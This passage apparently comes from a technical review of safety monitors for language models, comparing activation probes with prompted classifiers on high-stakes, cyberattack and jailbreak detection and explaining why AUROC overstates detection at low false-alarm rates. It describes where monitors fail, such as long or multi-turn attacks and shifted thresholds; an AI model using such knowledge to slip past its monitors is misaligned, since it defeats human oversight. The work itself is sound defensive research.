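GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations. The researchers told it to use its prior knowledge to judge whether a situation was high-stakes, but didn't define the term. They checked 20 conversations from each dataset by hand, and agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the time and with one another 77.6% of the time, so the labels seem about as good as a person's. Both rates were lower, at 75% and 58%, for the prompts written to provoke harmful answers, where cultural background often matters.

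This set-up probably favours the probes and the fine-tuned models, because they were trained on GPT-4o's labels and then tested on how well they agreed with GPT-4o. A prompted classifier had to rely on its own interpretation of "high-stakes". The more advanced Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3, which the researchers also tried, averaged 0.960 and 0.958, slightly below the best figure for Llama 70B. The researchers suggest this may be because these models interpret "high-stakes" differently. In practice, a company could usually put a written policy in the prompt, which would make such disagreements less common.

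The choice of prompt templates also favours the prompted models. The researchers picked each model's template by its AUROC on labelled examples from four of the six test datasets, so the template may suit those datasets better than it would suit an unfamiliar one. They had no such examples for the mental health posts, on which the probes did unusually badly, or for the prompts written to provoke harmful answers, on which the probes did unusually well.

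Removing the ambiguous conversations may have helped one kind of monitor more than the other, because a probe and a large language model could well differ most on borderline cases. The published results don't show whether it did.

The researchers also balanced each test set so that half of the conversations were high-stakes, which leaves fewer low-stakes conversations for setting a strict threshold. The smallest test set has 86 conversations, of which 43 are low-stakes, so a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 2.3%. Even the largest has only about 1,500 low-stakes conversations, and the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the 15 that score highest. The gap between 43% and 55% is therefore less certain than it looks.

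Tillman and Mossing found that some probes beat prompting without any such help. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference to the milder shift between training and test data in that study and to the care they themselves took with their prompts. David and Fomin raised probes' AUROC on out-of-distribution inputs by up to about 0.04 by adding a short classification instruction after the user's message.

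### Detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested monitors for a narrower kind of harm, requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they resemble requests from people who defend computer systems and, to some extent, ordinary coding requests. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompted classifiers included the same model, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Flash Lite.

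The training set was small, with 3,175 examples, and only 41 of them were attacks spread over several turns of conversation. For each probe design, the researchers trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on a separate validation set. They also used the validation set to choose the threshold. The aim was to make this weighted error as small as possible:

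error = (w_1 e_1 + … + w_k e_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

Here e_i is the error rate on dataset i, which is the share of harmless inputs that the monitor flags or the share of attacks that it misses. The weight w_i is 50 for ordinary traffic, 5 for attacks and 2 for hard negatives, so flagging an extra 0.1% of ordinary prompts counts as much as missing an extra 1% of attacks. The researchers chose these weights because real attacks are very rare and because they wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary traffic but would accept occasional ones on hard negatives.

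The same formula summarises each monitor's performance on the test data. Two of the nine test sets are ordinary traffic, and they account for 100 of the 129 units of weight. A monitor can therefore have an overall error of 2% and still miss a tenth or more of the attacks.

### Pooling for very long inputs

The longest test inputs contain about a million tokens, mostly computer code. The probes were trained only on much shorter inputs, and common pooling rules fail at this length. Suppose the earlier message, with ten dangerous tokens that score +5 each, also contains 900,000 harmless tokens that score −1 each. Mean pooling gives it a score of almost −1. Attention pooling, with the same attention scores as before, gives the ten dangerous tokens only 0.06% of the total weight, for a score of −0.996. Both scores are nearly identical to the −1 that entirely harmless code would receive.

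Kramár and colleagues propose two alternatives. The first, which they call MultiMax, extends maximum pooling. A small neural network first transforms each token's activations into a vector y_t. The probe then has several learned scoring vectors v_1 to v_H, known as heads. Each head finds the token that scores highest on it, and the probe adds up the results:

s = max_t (v_1·y_t) + … + max_t (v_H·y_t)

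Because this method doesn't average scores, harmless text can't dilute the signal. With one head, the example scores +5 no matter how much code surrounds the request. As usual with maximum pooling, a stray high score can cause a false alarm.

The second alternative is a rolling window. Each head computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens, and the probe uses the highest of these averages. If the tokens in a window have equal weight, the dangerous request still scores +5, but one stray token at +5 among nine at −1 gives (5 − 9)/10, or −0.4. So a high score usually has to persist over several tokens to raise an alarm.

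McKenzie and colleagues had already tried a simpler version with 40-token windows and no attention weights, and it did worse than averaging over the whole text. But their texts were much shorter, and they thought judging the stakes often required the whole conversation. A request for help with an attack, by contrast, may take only a sentence.

On long inputs, MultiMax missed few attacks but flagged many ordinary prompts, as expected. A probe trained and run with it missed 0.4% of attacks and flagged 7.8% of ordinary prompts. Another version, with 20 heads, flagged 82% of ordinary prompts. The rolling-window probe balanced the two errors much better, missing 3.0% of attacks and flagging 1.2% of ordinary prompts, and the researchers chose it for their further experiments.

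### Results by kind of input

The table shows the percentage of each kind of input that a monitor got wrong. For harmless inputs this is the false positive rate, and for attacks it is the percentage missed.

| | Flash | Pro | Flash Lite | Mean linear probe | Attention probe | Rolling-window probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary, long | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
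| Hard negatives, short | 14.1 | 6.7 | 25.5 | 11.4 | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| Hard negatives, multi-turn | 19.7 | 13.1 | 14.8 | 8.2 | 3.3 | 11.5 |
| Attacks, short | 8.6 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Attacks, multi-turn | 13.5 | 20.9 | 27.4 | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 |
| Attacks, long | 6.1 | 13.4 | 55.4 | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 |
| Overall weighted error | 2.04 | 2.21 | 3.71 | 6.18 | 3.53 | 2.64 |

Short attacks are the most similar to the probes' training data. The rolling-window probe and Flash each missed 8.6% of these attacks, and the plain attention probe missed slightly more. Pro missed nearly twice as many as Flash, perhaps because it had a higher threshold for classifying a request as harmful.

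The short hard negatives are harmless questions about security, such as how attackers carried out a well-known data breach. The rolling-window probe and Pro each wrongly flagged 6.7% of them, Flash flagged more than twice that share, and Flash Lite flagged a quarter. The probes had an advantage here because they were trained on similar questions that cybersecurity experts had collected and labelled, while the prompted classifiers had only a general instruction.

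Prompted classifiers have their clearest advantage on multi-turn attacks, conversations that start harmlessly and become malicious over several turns. Flash missed 13.5% of these attacks, while the rolling-window probe missed 26.3%. The 41 training examples may have been too few for the probe to learn the pattern.

But Flash also flagged more of the harmless multi-turn conversations, 12 of 61 (19.7%) against the probe's 7 (11.5%), so part of the gap in attacks caught could come from the choice of threshold. These counts are too small to say much. Lowering the probe's threshold would catch more attacks but would also cause more false alarms on everything else.

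The worst failures were on long attacks, where the mean linear probe missed 99% and the plain attention probe missed 88%. The plain attention probe had been among the best designs in the researchers' tests on public datasets, where training and test texts came from the same source. Its median AUROC of about 0.98 in those tests did not predict its failures on long inputs.

Some probes still handle long inputs well. The rolling-window probe missed half as many long attacks as Flash, although it was trained only on short inputs. An ordinary attention probe trained on long inputs missed 1.3%. Prompted classifiers can also do badly on long inputs, as Flash Lite did when it missed 55% of the attacks. Flash Lite also flagged very few ordinary long prompts, which suggests that it mostly failed to detect the request among the code.

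### Which monitor had the lowest error overall?

The overall error also covers two sets of attacks that the researchers designed to get past monitors. Flash has the lowest error at 2.04%, followed by Pro at 2.21%. The attention probe trained on long inputs has an error of 2.38%, and a variant of the rolling-window probe that switches to MultiMax pooling at inference has an error of 2.50%. The selected rolling-window probe has an error of 2.64%.

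The variant with MultiMax pooling beats only Flash Lite in Kramár and colleagues' results, although they write that it outperforms all the language models.

With the weights that the researchers state, Flash's error rates give an overall error of about 3.1%, not the published 2.04%. The published figures match if a missed attack has a weight of 2 instead of 5. With the stated weights, Flash would still come first, followed by the MultiMax variant at about 3.6%, and Pro and the selected probe would be nearly level at about 4.2%. Flash therefore beats the probes with either set of weights, but whether Pro does depends on which set is correct.

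The ranking changes more if missed attacks matter less. In an appendix, the researchers repeat the comparison with a lower weight on missed attacks. They choose new thresholds for the probes to suit this weighting, while Flash and Pro give the same verdicts as before. The selected probe then has an error of 0.88%, against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. Its stricter threshold makes it miss 17% of short attacks and 39% of multi-turn ones.

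The differences are also small compared with the uncertainty. On the 812 ordinary long prompts, Flash raised 6 false alarms and the selected probe raised 10. Because false alarms on ordinary traffic have a high weight, the probe's four additional false alarms account for about 0.2 of the 0.6 percentage point difference between the two monitors.

The researchers' error bars are wide and overlap for most of the leading methods. A probe's error bars show how much its result would vary with another 100 random starting points, while a language model's show the effect of having a limited number of test cases.

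The evidence for a difference between good and bad probes is much firmer. The researchers repeatedly resampled their 100 training runs to see how often one design would beat another. The rolling-window probe beat the mean linear probe every time, but the researchers could not tell which of the top designs was best.

One of these probes came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe with an overall error of 2.53%, and it rediscovered something like MultiMax in the process. AlphaEvolve had an advantage because the scores that guided its search included results on long inputs, while the other designs were not run on long inputs until the final test.

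A carefully designed probe and a good prompted classifier perform about equally well on this task, and the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. This result depends on the careful design, because the simplest probe would have missed almost every long attack.

### When the test resembles the training data

In a third study, probes did even better, but the test was easier for them because the training and test prompts came from separate parts of the same collection. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) used WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts. Their probes read layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B and averaged the activations over all tokens. They tested a linear probe and one that also includes products of activations, which lets it respond to combinations, such as two activations that suggest harm only when both are large.

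They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, with the true positive rate R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A linear probe with about 5,400 parameters matched or beat models with billions of parameters. It scored 86.9%, and the more complex probe scored 88.5%. Among the prompted models, GPT-4o-mini scored 86.6%, Claude 3 Haiku 83.2% and o3-mini 82.0%. Two fine-tuned safety classifiers scored lower, with Llama Guard 3 8B at 76.9% and ShieldGemma 2B at 69.9%.

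The probes were trained on tens of thousands of prompts labelled to the same standard as the test. The prompted models got one set of instructions, which the researchers say they hadn't tuned much. The instructions asked for a strict classifier and said to count a dual-use question as harmful if a detailed answer could help someone do serious harm, even when the user seemed merely curious. If the people who labelled WildGuardMix were more lenient, a model would lose points for following its instructions. The three prompted models were also small or fairly inexpensive, and much stronger ones are now available. The results are good evidence that a probe that uses little compute works well when labelled data are plentiful, but they provide little evidence about unfamiliar requests.

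Oldfield and colleagues also tested their probes on three other datasets, with more mixed results. The linear probe caught 99% of the 200 plainly harmful requests in HarmBench. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts to a chatbot, it caught 79% of the toxic prompts and flagged 12.5% of the permitted ones. The more complex probe flagged 8.0% of the permitted prompts and caught slightly more of the toxic ones. On texts that OpenAI had labelled for content moderation, the linear probe caught 85% of the harmful texts but flagged a third of the harmless ones.

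The researchers attribute many of these false alarms to different standards of what is acceptable. For instance, the probes flagged a request for bikini wallpapers, which ToxicChat counts as harmless. A probe learns the standard in its training labels and applies it to every new dataset. A prompted classifier's instructions could include the new standard, but the study doesn't test how much that would help, because it compares probes with prompted models only on WildGuardMix.

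### Different monitors miss different requests

Which monitor does better can also depend on the kind of request. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a prompted classifier caught 85.8% of plainly harmful requests, while an activation probe with its threshold at 0.5 caught 69.7%. On jailbreaks, the probe did better, catching 71.2% compared with 60.0% for the classifier. That lead disappeared when the researchers raised the probe's threshold to 0.9, where it caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 3.7% of harmless inputs.

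Fine-tuned classifiers can fail just as badly outside their training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports results for two existing classifiers trained to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. One flagged only 4.2% of harmless inputs but missed 92% of the injections hidden in outside material. It also missed all the plainly harmful requests, which it was never trained to find. The other caught 99.8% of the malicious inputs but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless ones.

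## Why can a monitor with a high AUROC miss most harm at an affordable false-alarm rate?

AUROC averages a monitor's true positive rate (TPR) over every false positive rate (FPR) from 0 to 100%, but the operator of a safety monitor may be able to tolerate an FPR of only 1%. FPRs up to 1% cover the leftmost hundredth of the ROC plot, so they can add at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A monitor that caught no harm at FPRs below 1% and all harm at higher FPRs would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

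A monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 can catch anywhere from none to about 96% of harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate. Real ROC curves are smoother than the ones that produce these extremes, but the range is still wide.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove a formula that helps explain this. AUROC equals 1 minus the average FPR across thresholds set at the score of each harmful case. With an AUROC of 0.95, an average of 5% of harmless cases score higher than a harmful one. In a million conversations, nearly all of them harmless, about 50,000 would rank above a typical harmful one.

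### Three monitors with the same AUROC

Suppose three monitors all give harmless cases normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their scores for harmful cases are also normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

AUROC = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)) and TPR = Φ((μ − t) / σ),

where t is the threshold and Φ(z) is again the share of a standard normal distribution below z. An FPR of 1% requires t = 2.33. If σ is 0.5, 1 or 2, setting μ to 1.84, 2.33 or 3.68 gives each monitor an AUROC of exactly 0.95. Their TPRs are very different:

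| Spread of harmful scores (σ) | 0.1% FPR | 1% FPR | 5% FPR | 10% FPR | 20% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 16.5% | 65.1% | 86.8% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 22.2% | 50.0% | 75.2% | 85.2% | 93.1% |
| 2 | 61.6% | 75.0% | 84.5% | 88.5% | 92.2% |

At a 1% FPR, the monitors catch about 17%, 50% and 75% of the harm. When σ is 0.5, harmful cases cluster around a score of 1.84, above most harmless cases but below the threshold of 2.33. When σ is 2, some harmful cases score like harmless ones, but many score far above any threshold the operator is likely to choose. A monitor might produce this wider spread if it easily detected blatant requests but rarely detected disguised ones.

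The monitors with σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 have the same AUROC, but their ROC curves cross at an FPR of 11%. The monitor with the wider spread (σ = 2) catches more harm below that rate and less above it. At a 20% FPR, it misses 7.8% of harmful cases, while the narrow one misses only 2.3%. The narrow one would therefore make the better first filter if a stronger monitor checked everything it flagged, but the wide one would be much better on its own at a 1% FPR.

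### When harm is rare

Even a good TPR at a 1% FPR can leave an operator with mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 1%. The monitor raises 50 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 200 is correct. In general, if π is the base rate,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

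Raising the TPR doesn't help much, because a monitor that caught all 100 harmful conversations at the same FPR would still be wrong in 99% of its alarms. For half the alarms to be correct at a TPR of 50%, the FPR would have to fall to 0.005%. At that FPR, the three monitors in the table would catch roughly 0, 6 and 46 of the 100 harmful conversations, if their scores followed a normal distribution that far into the tail.

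AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can't show an operator what share of flags will be correct. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes the same point about tools that predict whether a person will commit violence. For a tool with an AUROC of 0.70, about 70% of "high-risk" flags are correct when half the people assessed become violent, about 25% when a tenth do, and about 10% when 3% do.

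Whether 10,000 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. If each alarm only sends the conversation to a second monitor that uses more compute, that monitor runs on just 1% of the traffic, so the added compute is small. If it kept 90% of the true alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, 45 true and 100 false alarms would remain, few enough for people to review. The 99% figure is probably optimistic, since a harmless conversation that one monitor wrongly flagged is more likely than most to be wrongly flagged by another. Sending all the alarms to human reviewers instead would take about 500 hours at three minutes each.

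If the monitor blocks every request it flags, then at the same operating point it refuses about 200 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. People such as security researchers and biologists would be refused more often, because more of their harmless requests resemble harmful ones. A developer might accept this to stop someone from building a biological weapon, but would hardly accept it to stop insults.

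### High AUROCs and modest detection rates

Real monitors show the same gap. At a 1% FPR, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations and their best prompted classifier only 55%, although both had AUROCs above 0.9. Gao tested monitors on high-stakes data from the same project and on a second task, predicting from a user's request whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse it. For each task, Gao compared a text-only monitor, an activation-only monitor, and a joint monitor that used both. On the refusal task, the text monitor also had forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model.

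Gao set a budget for false alarms, chose each threshold on separate data, and then measured what happened on the test data. These are the results for a budget of 5%:

| Task | Monitor | AUROC | TPR | Actual FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Text | 0.940 | 38% | 0.3% |
| High-stakes | Activations | 0.945 | 50% | 1.0% |
| High-stakes | Joint | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% |
| Refusal | Text | 0.899 | 61% | 4.7% |
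| Refusal | Activations | 0.934 | 72% | 1.8% |
| Refusal | Joint | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% |

The joint monitors have AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, but at the smaller false-alarm budget they miss 36% of the high-stakes inputs and 28% of the refusals. At a budget of 10%, they miss 26% and 22%. Gao had decided in advance that a usable monitor should catch at least 80% at both budgets, and neither monitor did. That threshold is Gao's own, and a service with a second line of defence might accept a lower one.

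AUROC also understates the differences between the high-stakes monitors. The joint monitor has an AUROC only 0.017 higher than the text monitor's, but it catches 26 percentage points more of the high-stakes inputs (95% interval 15 to 43 points).

The actual FPRs are well below 5% in most rows because Gao chose cautious thresholds that were very unlikely to exceed that budget. This caution caused some of the misses. The effect was small on the refusal task, where an ordinary 5% threshold would have raised the activation monitor's TPR only from 72% to 75%. Both joint monitors did better than expected from their AUROCs. If their scores were normally distributed with equal spreads for positive and negative cases, they would have caught 48% and 57% at the same actual FPRs.

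Of the 969 refusal requests, 207 appeared in both the training and test data. On the other 762, the joint monitor had an AUROC of 0.943 and a TPR of 71%, so the overlap doesn't explain the result.

Gao also trained a version of the activation monitor to optimise the area under the ROC curve only between FPRs of 0 and 10%. Compared with the usual training, this lowered AUROC on the refusal task from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% FPR limit it raised the TPR from 78% to 81% and lowered the actual FPR from 8.7% to 6.7%. Anyone choosing between the two versions by AUROC would have picked the worse one for that limit.

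This was an exploratory test, and Gao had already looked at the test results. The TPR of a version trained for the 5% budget fell from 72% to 57%. The experiment is good evidence that AUROC and detection at a low FPR can move in opposite directions, but it gives little reason to expect that this kind of training will usually help.

### Five probes with both measures

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports both AUROC and TPR at a 1% FPR for five probes on Llama-3.1-8B. Three are logistic regressions with last-token, mean or attention pooling. The other two are difference-of-means probes, whose direction runs from the average activation of the harmless examples to that of the harmful ones. The behaviours tested include sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim.

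A selection of their results shows how loosely the two measures are connected:

| Test data | Probe | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, like the training data | Logistic, last token | 0.968 | 68.4% |
| High-stakes, like the training data | Difference of means, mean | 0.962 | 39.8% |
| High-stakes, outside conversations | Logistic, mean | 0.774 | 5.1% |
| High-stakes, outside conversations | Logistic, attention | 0.755 | 7.3% |
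| High-stakes, outside conversations | Logistic, last token | 0.686 | 5.5% |
| Sycophancy, new subject | Difference of means, last token | 0.879 | 20.0% |
| Sycophancy, new subject | Logistic, attention | 0.861 | 5.0% |

The AUROCs in the first two rows differ by only 0.006, but one probe catches 68% of high-stakes cases and the other 40%. If each probe's scores were normally distributed with the same spread for high-stakes and other cases, both probes would catch about 60%.

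On the outside conversations, the last-token logistic probe has the lowest AUROC of the five probes (0.686), and the mean-pooled one has the highest (0.774). At a 1% FPR, the two catch almost the same share of high-stakes conversations, and the last-token probe's tiny lead could easily be chance. All five probes catch between 2% and 7% at that FPR, while flagging conversations at random at the same rate would catch 1%. An operator limited to a 1% FPR would therefore get almost no benefit from either probe, despite the difference in AUROC.

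The gap on sycophancy, 20% against 5%, is less certain than its size suggests, because the test set has only 500 harmless examples and the threshold depends on the five that score highest.

Bajwa and Poesio still use AUROC as their main measure. They argue that accuracy requires a threshold, and that no single threshold is comparable across different kinds of probe. This is a good argument against comparing accuracy at one shared threshold, but it doesn't apply to TPR at a fixed FPR, because each probe then gets its own threshold.

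### A larger loss after transfer

Detection at a limited FPR can also deteriorate faster than AUROC when conditions change. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) presents a way to train a probe on one language model and use it on another. The two models' activations have no common coordinates, so a probe trained on one model's activations can't be applied directly to the other's. The probe instead takes as input the angles between a text's activations and those of a fixed set of reference texts, which both models process.

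In the safety test, the probe predicts whether Llama Guard 3, a fine-tuned safety classifier, would label a model's reply unsafe. The table compares probes used on the model they were trained on with probes transferred from another model. The false-positive rate is 10%, which allows ten times as many false alarms as a 1% rate.

| Prompts | AUROC, same model | AUROC, transferred | TPR at 10% FPR, same model | TPR at 10% FPR, transferred |
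|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 82.0% | 63.5% |
| Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 65.9% | 53.0% |

On Toxic-chat, AUROC falls by about 4 points on a 100-point scale and the TPR falls by 13. Bakker and Louizos conclude that fragility is more visible in the TPR. Part of the difference comes from the scales, since a useless monitor has an AUROC of 0.5 but a TPR of 10% at this FPR. As a share of the advantage over a useless monitor, the losses on Toxic-chat are 10% for AUROC and 23% for the TPR. On BeaverTails the losses are much closer, at 19% and 26%, but these figures are noisy, with a standard error of 10.5 points on the transferred probes' TPR.

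### Measuring the useful part of the curve

The most direct alternative to AUROC is the TPR at a fixed FPR, which is the share of harm the monitor would catch within a given false-alarm limit. Someone has to choose that limit, though, and a monitor that looks good at 1% may look poor at 0.1%. Like AUROC, this measure also depends on which harmless cases are in the test set. Cunningham and colleagues included many borderline prompts among their harmless cases and expected a much higher FPR on that set than on ordinary conversations. A threshold that gives a 1% FPR on such a test might give far less than 1% in use.

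Measuring TPR at 1% FPR requires many harmless test cases. With fewer than 100, a single false alarm puts the FPR above 1%, so the TPR "at 1% FPR" is the share of harmful cases that score higher than every harmless one. A single odd harmless case can then change the result completely. Bajwa and Poesio sensibly omit the figure for such test sets, including one with 27 honest examples.

Having slightly more than 100 harmless cases isn't much better. The equal-spread monitor from the first table has a true TPR of 50% at a 1% FPR. If a tester has 100 harmless cases and sets the threshold to allow one false alarm, the true FPR at that threshold could plausibly be between 0.2% and 5.4%, and the TPR between 31% and 77%. With 1,000 harmless cases, the TPR range narrows to 41–59%, and with 10,000, to 47–53%. These ranges leave out the error from having a limited number of harmful cases.

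Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR, β, so it depends less on any single point on the curve. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* defines it equivalently as the chance that a random harmful case outscores a random harmless one and that the harmless one is among the top-scoring fraction β of harmless cases. Dividing the area by β gives the average TPR over that range.

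The raw area is hard to interpret, because a perfect monitor scores only 0.1 when β is 10%. *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* gives a standard correction:

standardised partial AUC = ½ × [1 + (partial AUC − β²/2) / (β − β²/2)].

This puts the partial AUC back on the usual scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The equal-spread monitor's partial AUC of 0.0705 up to a 10% FPR becomes 0.84.

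Whether two ROC curves differ significantly can depend on the range of FPRs used to compare them. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes McClish's analysis of one person's readings of CT scans with and without the patient's clinical history. The two ROC curves differed significantly at an FPR of exactly 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

Partial AUC still gives most of its weight to the higher FPRs in its range. If β is 10%, FPRs from 5% to 10% make up half the range and those below 1% only a tenth. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by using log-space AUROC, which plots the FPR on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They chose it because they found ordinary AUROC unreliable at low FPRs and the TPR at a single FPR too noisy.

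For the three imaginary monitors, the measures compare as follows, with both areas expressed as an average TPR:

| σ | AUROC | Partial AUC, 0–10% FPR | Log-space AUROC, 0.1–10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 58% | 28% | 16.5% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 71% | 51% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 83% | 75% | 75.0% |

Log-space AUROC separates the monitors much more clearly than partial AUC does. It seems useful for comparing designs before anyone has set a limit on false alarms. But it requires thousands of harmless cases, because with only 1,000 the left end of the range depends on a single false alarm. It also doesn't give the TPR at the threshold the operator will choose.

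A precision–recall curve plots precision against the TPR (recall). Unlike the ROC curve, it shows what share of alarms are false, but only for the base rate in the test set. At a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 1%, precision is 98% if half the test cases are harmful and 0.5% if one in 10,000 is. Researchers who test on balanced data therefore have to recalculate precision with a realistic base rate, which they may not know.

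McDermott and colleagues dispute the claim that the area under this curve, AUPRC, is a better summary than AUROC when harmful cases are rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim. Both measures fall when harmless cases outscore harmful ones. AUROC counts all of these mistakes equally, while AUPRC divides the FPR at each threshold by the share of all cases the monitor flags there. Mistakes among the highest scores therefore lower AUPRC the most, because the monitor flags few cases at those thresholds.

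McDermott and colleagues base the choice between AUROC and AUPRC on how bad each kind of error is, rather than on how rare harm is. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are much worse than misses, and AUROC when misses are worse or nobody yet knows how bad each error is. A first filter that must miss very little fits their case for AUROC, and a monitor that blocks users on its own is closer to their case for AUPRC. They also warn that AUPRC can favour improvements for groups in which positive cases are common. In a simulation of two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing changes by AUPRC improved the ranking within the 5% group and sometimes worsened it within the 1% group. A monitor tuned this way might get better on cybersecurity questions, where attacks are relatively common, and worse on the rest of the traffic.

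A weighted error, like the one Kramár and colleagues used for Gemini, measures a monitor at the threshold its operator would use. They weighted the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate. Someone has to choose such weights, and the implications of that choice can be hard to see. In a million conversations with 100 attacks, the ten-to-one weighting means that missing one attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If the million included only one attack, missing it would count as much as about 100,000 false alarms.

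## Will a threshold chosen in testing hold in deployment?

A threshold chosen in testing often won't hold in deployment. An operator might set it so that 1% of harmless test cases raise an alarm, but scores in deployment may be higher or lower than in testing. If every score rises by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but more harmless cases raise an alarm.

### Two perfect AUROCs and no shared threshold

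Suppose a tester has two datasets of equal size, each half harmful and half harmless, and a monitor gives these scores:

| | Harmless cases | Harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Dataset B | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.8 to 0.9 |

Within each dataset, every harmful case scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1.0 on both A and B, and the mean is also 1.0. But no single threshold works for both. A threshold of 0.35 works perfectly on A but flags every harmless case in B, and a threshold of 0.75 works perfectly on B but misses every harmful case in A.

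The problem shows up if the tester pools the two datasets before computing AUROC. A random harmful case and a random harmless case are each equally likely to come from A or B, so each of the four combinations has probability one quarter. The monitor ranks the pair wrongly only when the harmful case comes from A and the harmless one from B, which makes the pooled AUROC 0.75.

Averages over datasets are common in this field. An operator can't tell from McKenzie and colleagues' mean over six datasets, for example, whether one threshold would suit all six.

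Pooling can also make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose a monitor ranks no better than chance within either dataset but scores everything in B above everything in A. If 90% of B is harmful and only 10% of A is, the pooled AUROC is 0.90 because the monitor distinguishes the datasets. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports a milder case. One score for detecting deception by a Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.732 within two of the test conditions. Pooling all conditions, including those in which the model was told to state falsehoods, raised the AUROC to 0.793, so the score was partly detecting which prompt the model had received.

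It is more informative to fix one threshold and give the true and false positive rates on each dataset, as Kramár and colleagues did for Gemini.

### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how far thresholds move in practice. They tested several jailbreak detectors, including a linear probe, on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first set each threshold to give a 5% false positive rate (FPR) on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. Then they applied it to real user prompts from ToxicChat. These are the results for the linear probe, with detection averaged over twelve kinds of jailbreak:

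| Monitored model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The probe raised two to four times as many false alarms as intended. When the researchers reset the threshold on a separate set of ToxicChat prompts, the FPR fell to about 5%, but the probe caught far fewer jailbreaks. On Vicuna, detection fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. The higher detection rates with the Dolly threshold had depended on false alarms that didn't show up in testing on Dolly.

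Another detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of known harmless and harmful prompts. It did worse, with false positive rates of 12% to 27%.

Bad luck in choosing the 200 prompts can't explain most of this. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone could plausibly push the FPR to about 9%, and most of their results were higher. MTK also raised fewer false alarms when they set its threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat than when they set it on Dolly.

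The threshold ended up too low partly because Dolly also supplied 300 of the probe's 800 harmless training prompts, so new Dolly prompts scored lower than prompts from real users. A builder who sets the threshold on held-back training data is likely to make the same mistake. This overlap can't be the whole explanation, because two detectors that didn't use Dolly as reference data also exceeded 5% on ToxicChat for all four models. Thresholds transferred better, though still not exactly, between ToxicChat and WildChat, a second collection of real user prompts.

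A small shift in the threshold can greatly change the share of attacks a monitor catches. For one kind of jailbreak on Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of attempts at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because most of the attempts had scores between the two thresholds.

### How many harmless cases does a threshold need?

Even if the test cases come from the right population, an operator needs enough of them. A common method is to choose the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the harmless test cases raise an alarm. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method 1,000 times, with around 500 harmless cases each time. In about half the simulations, the true FPR was above 5%.

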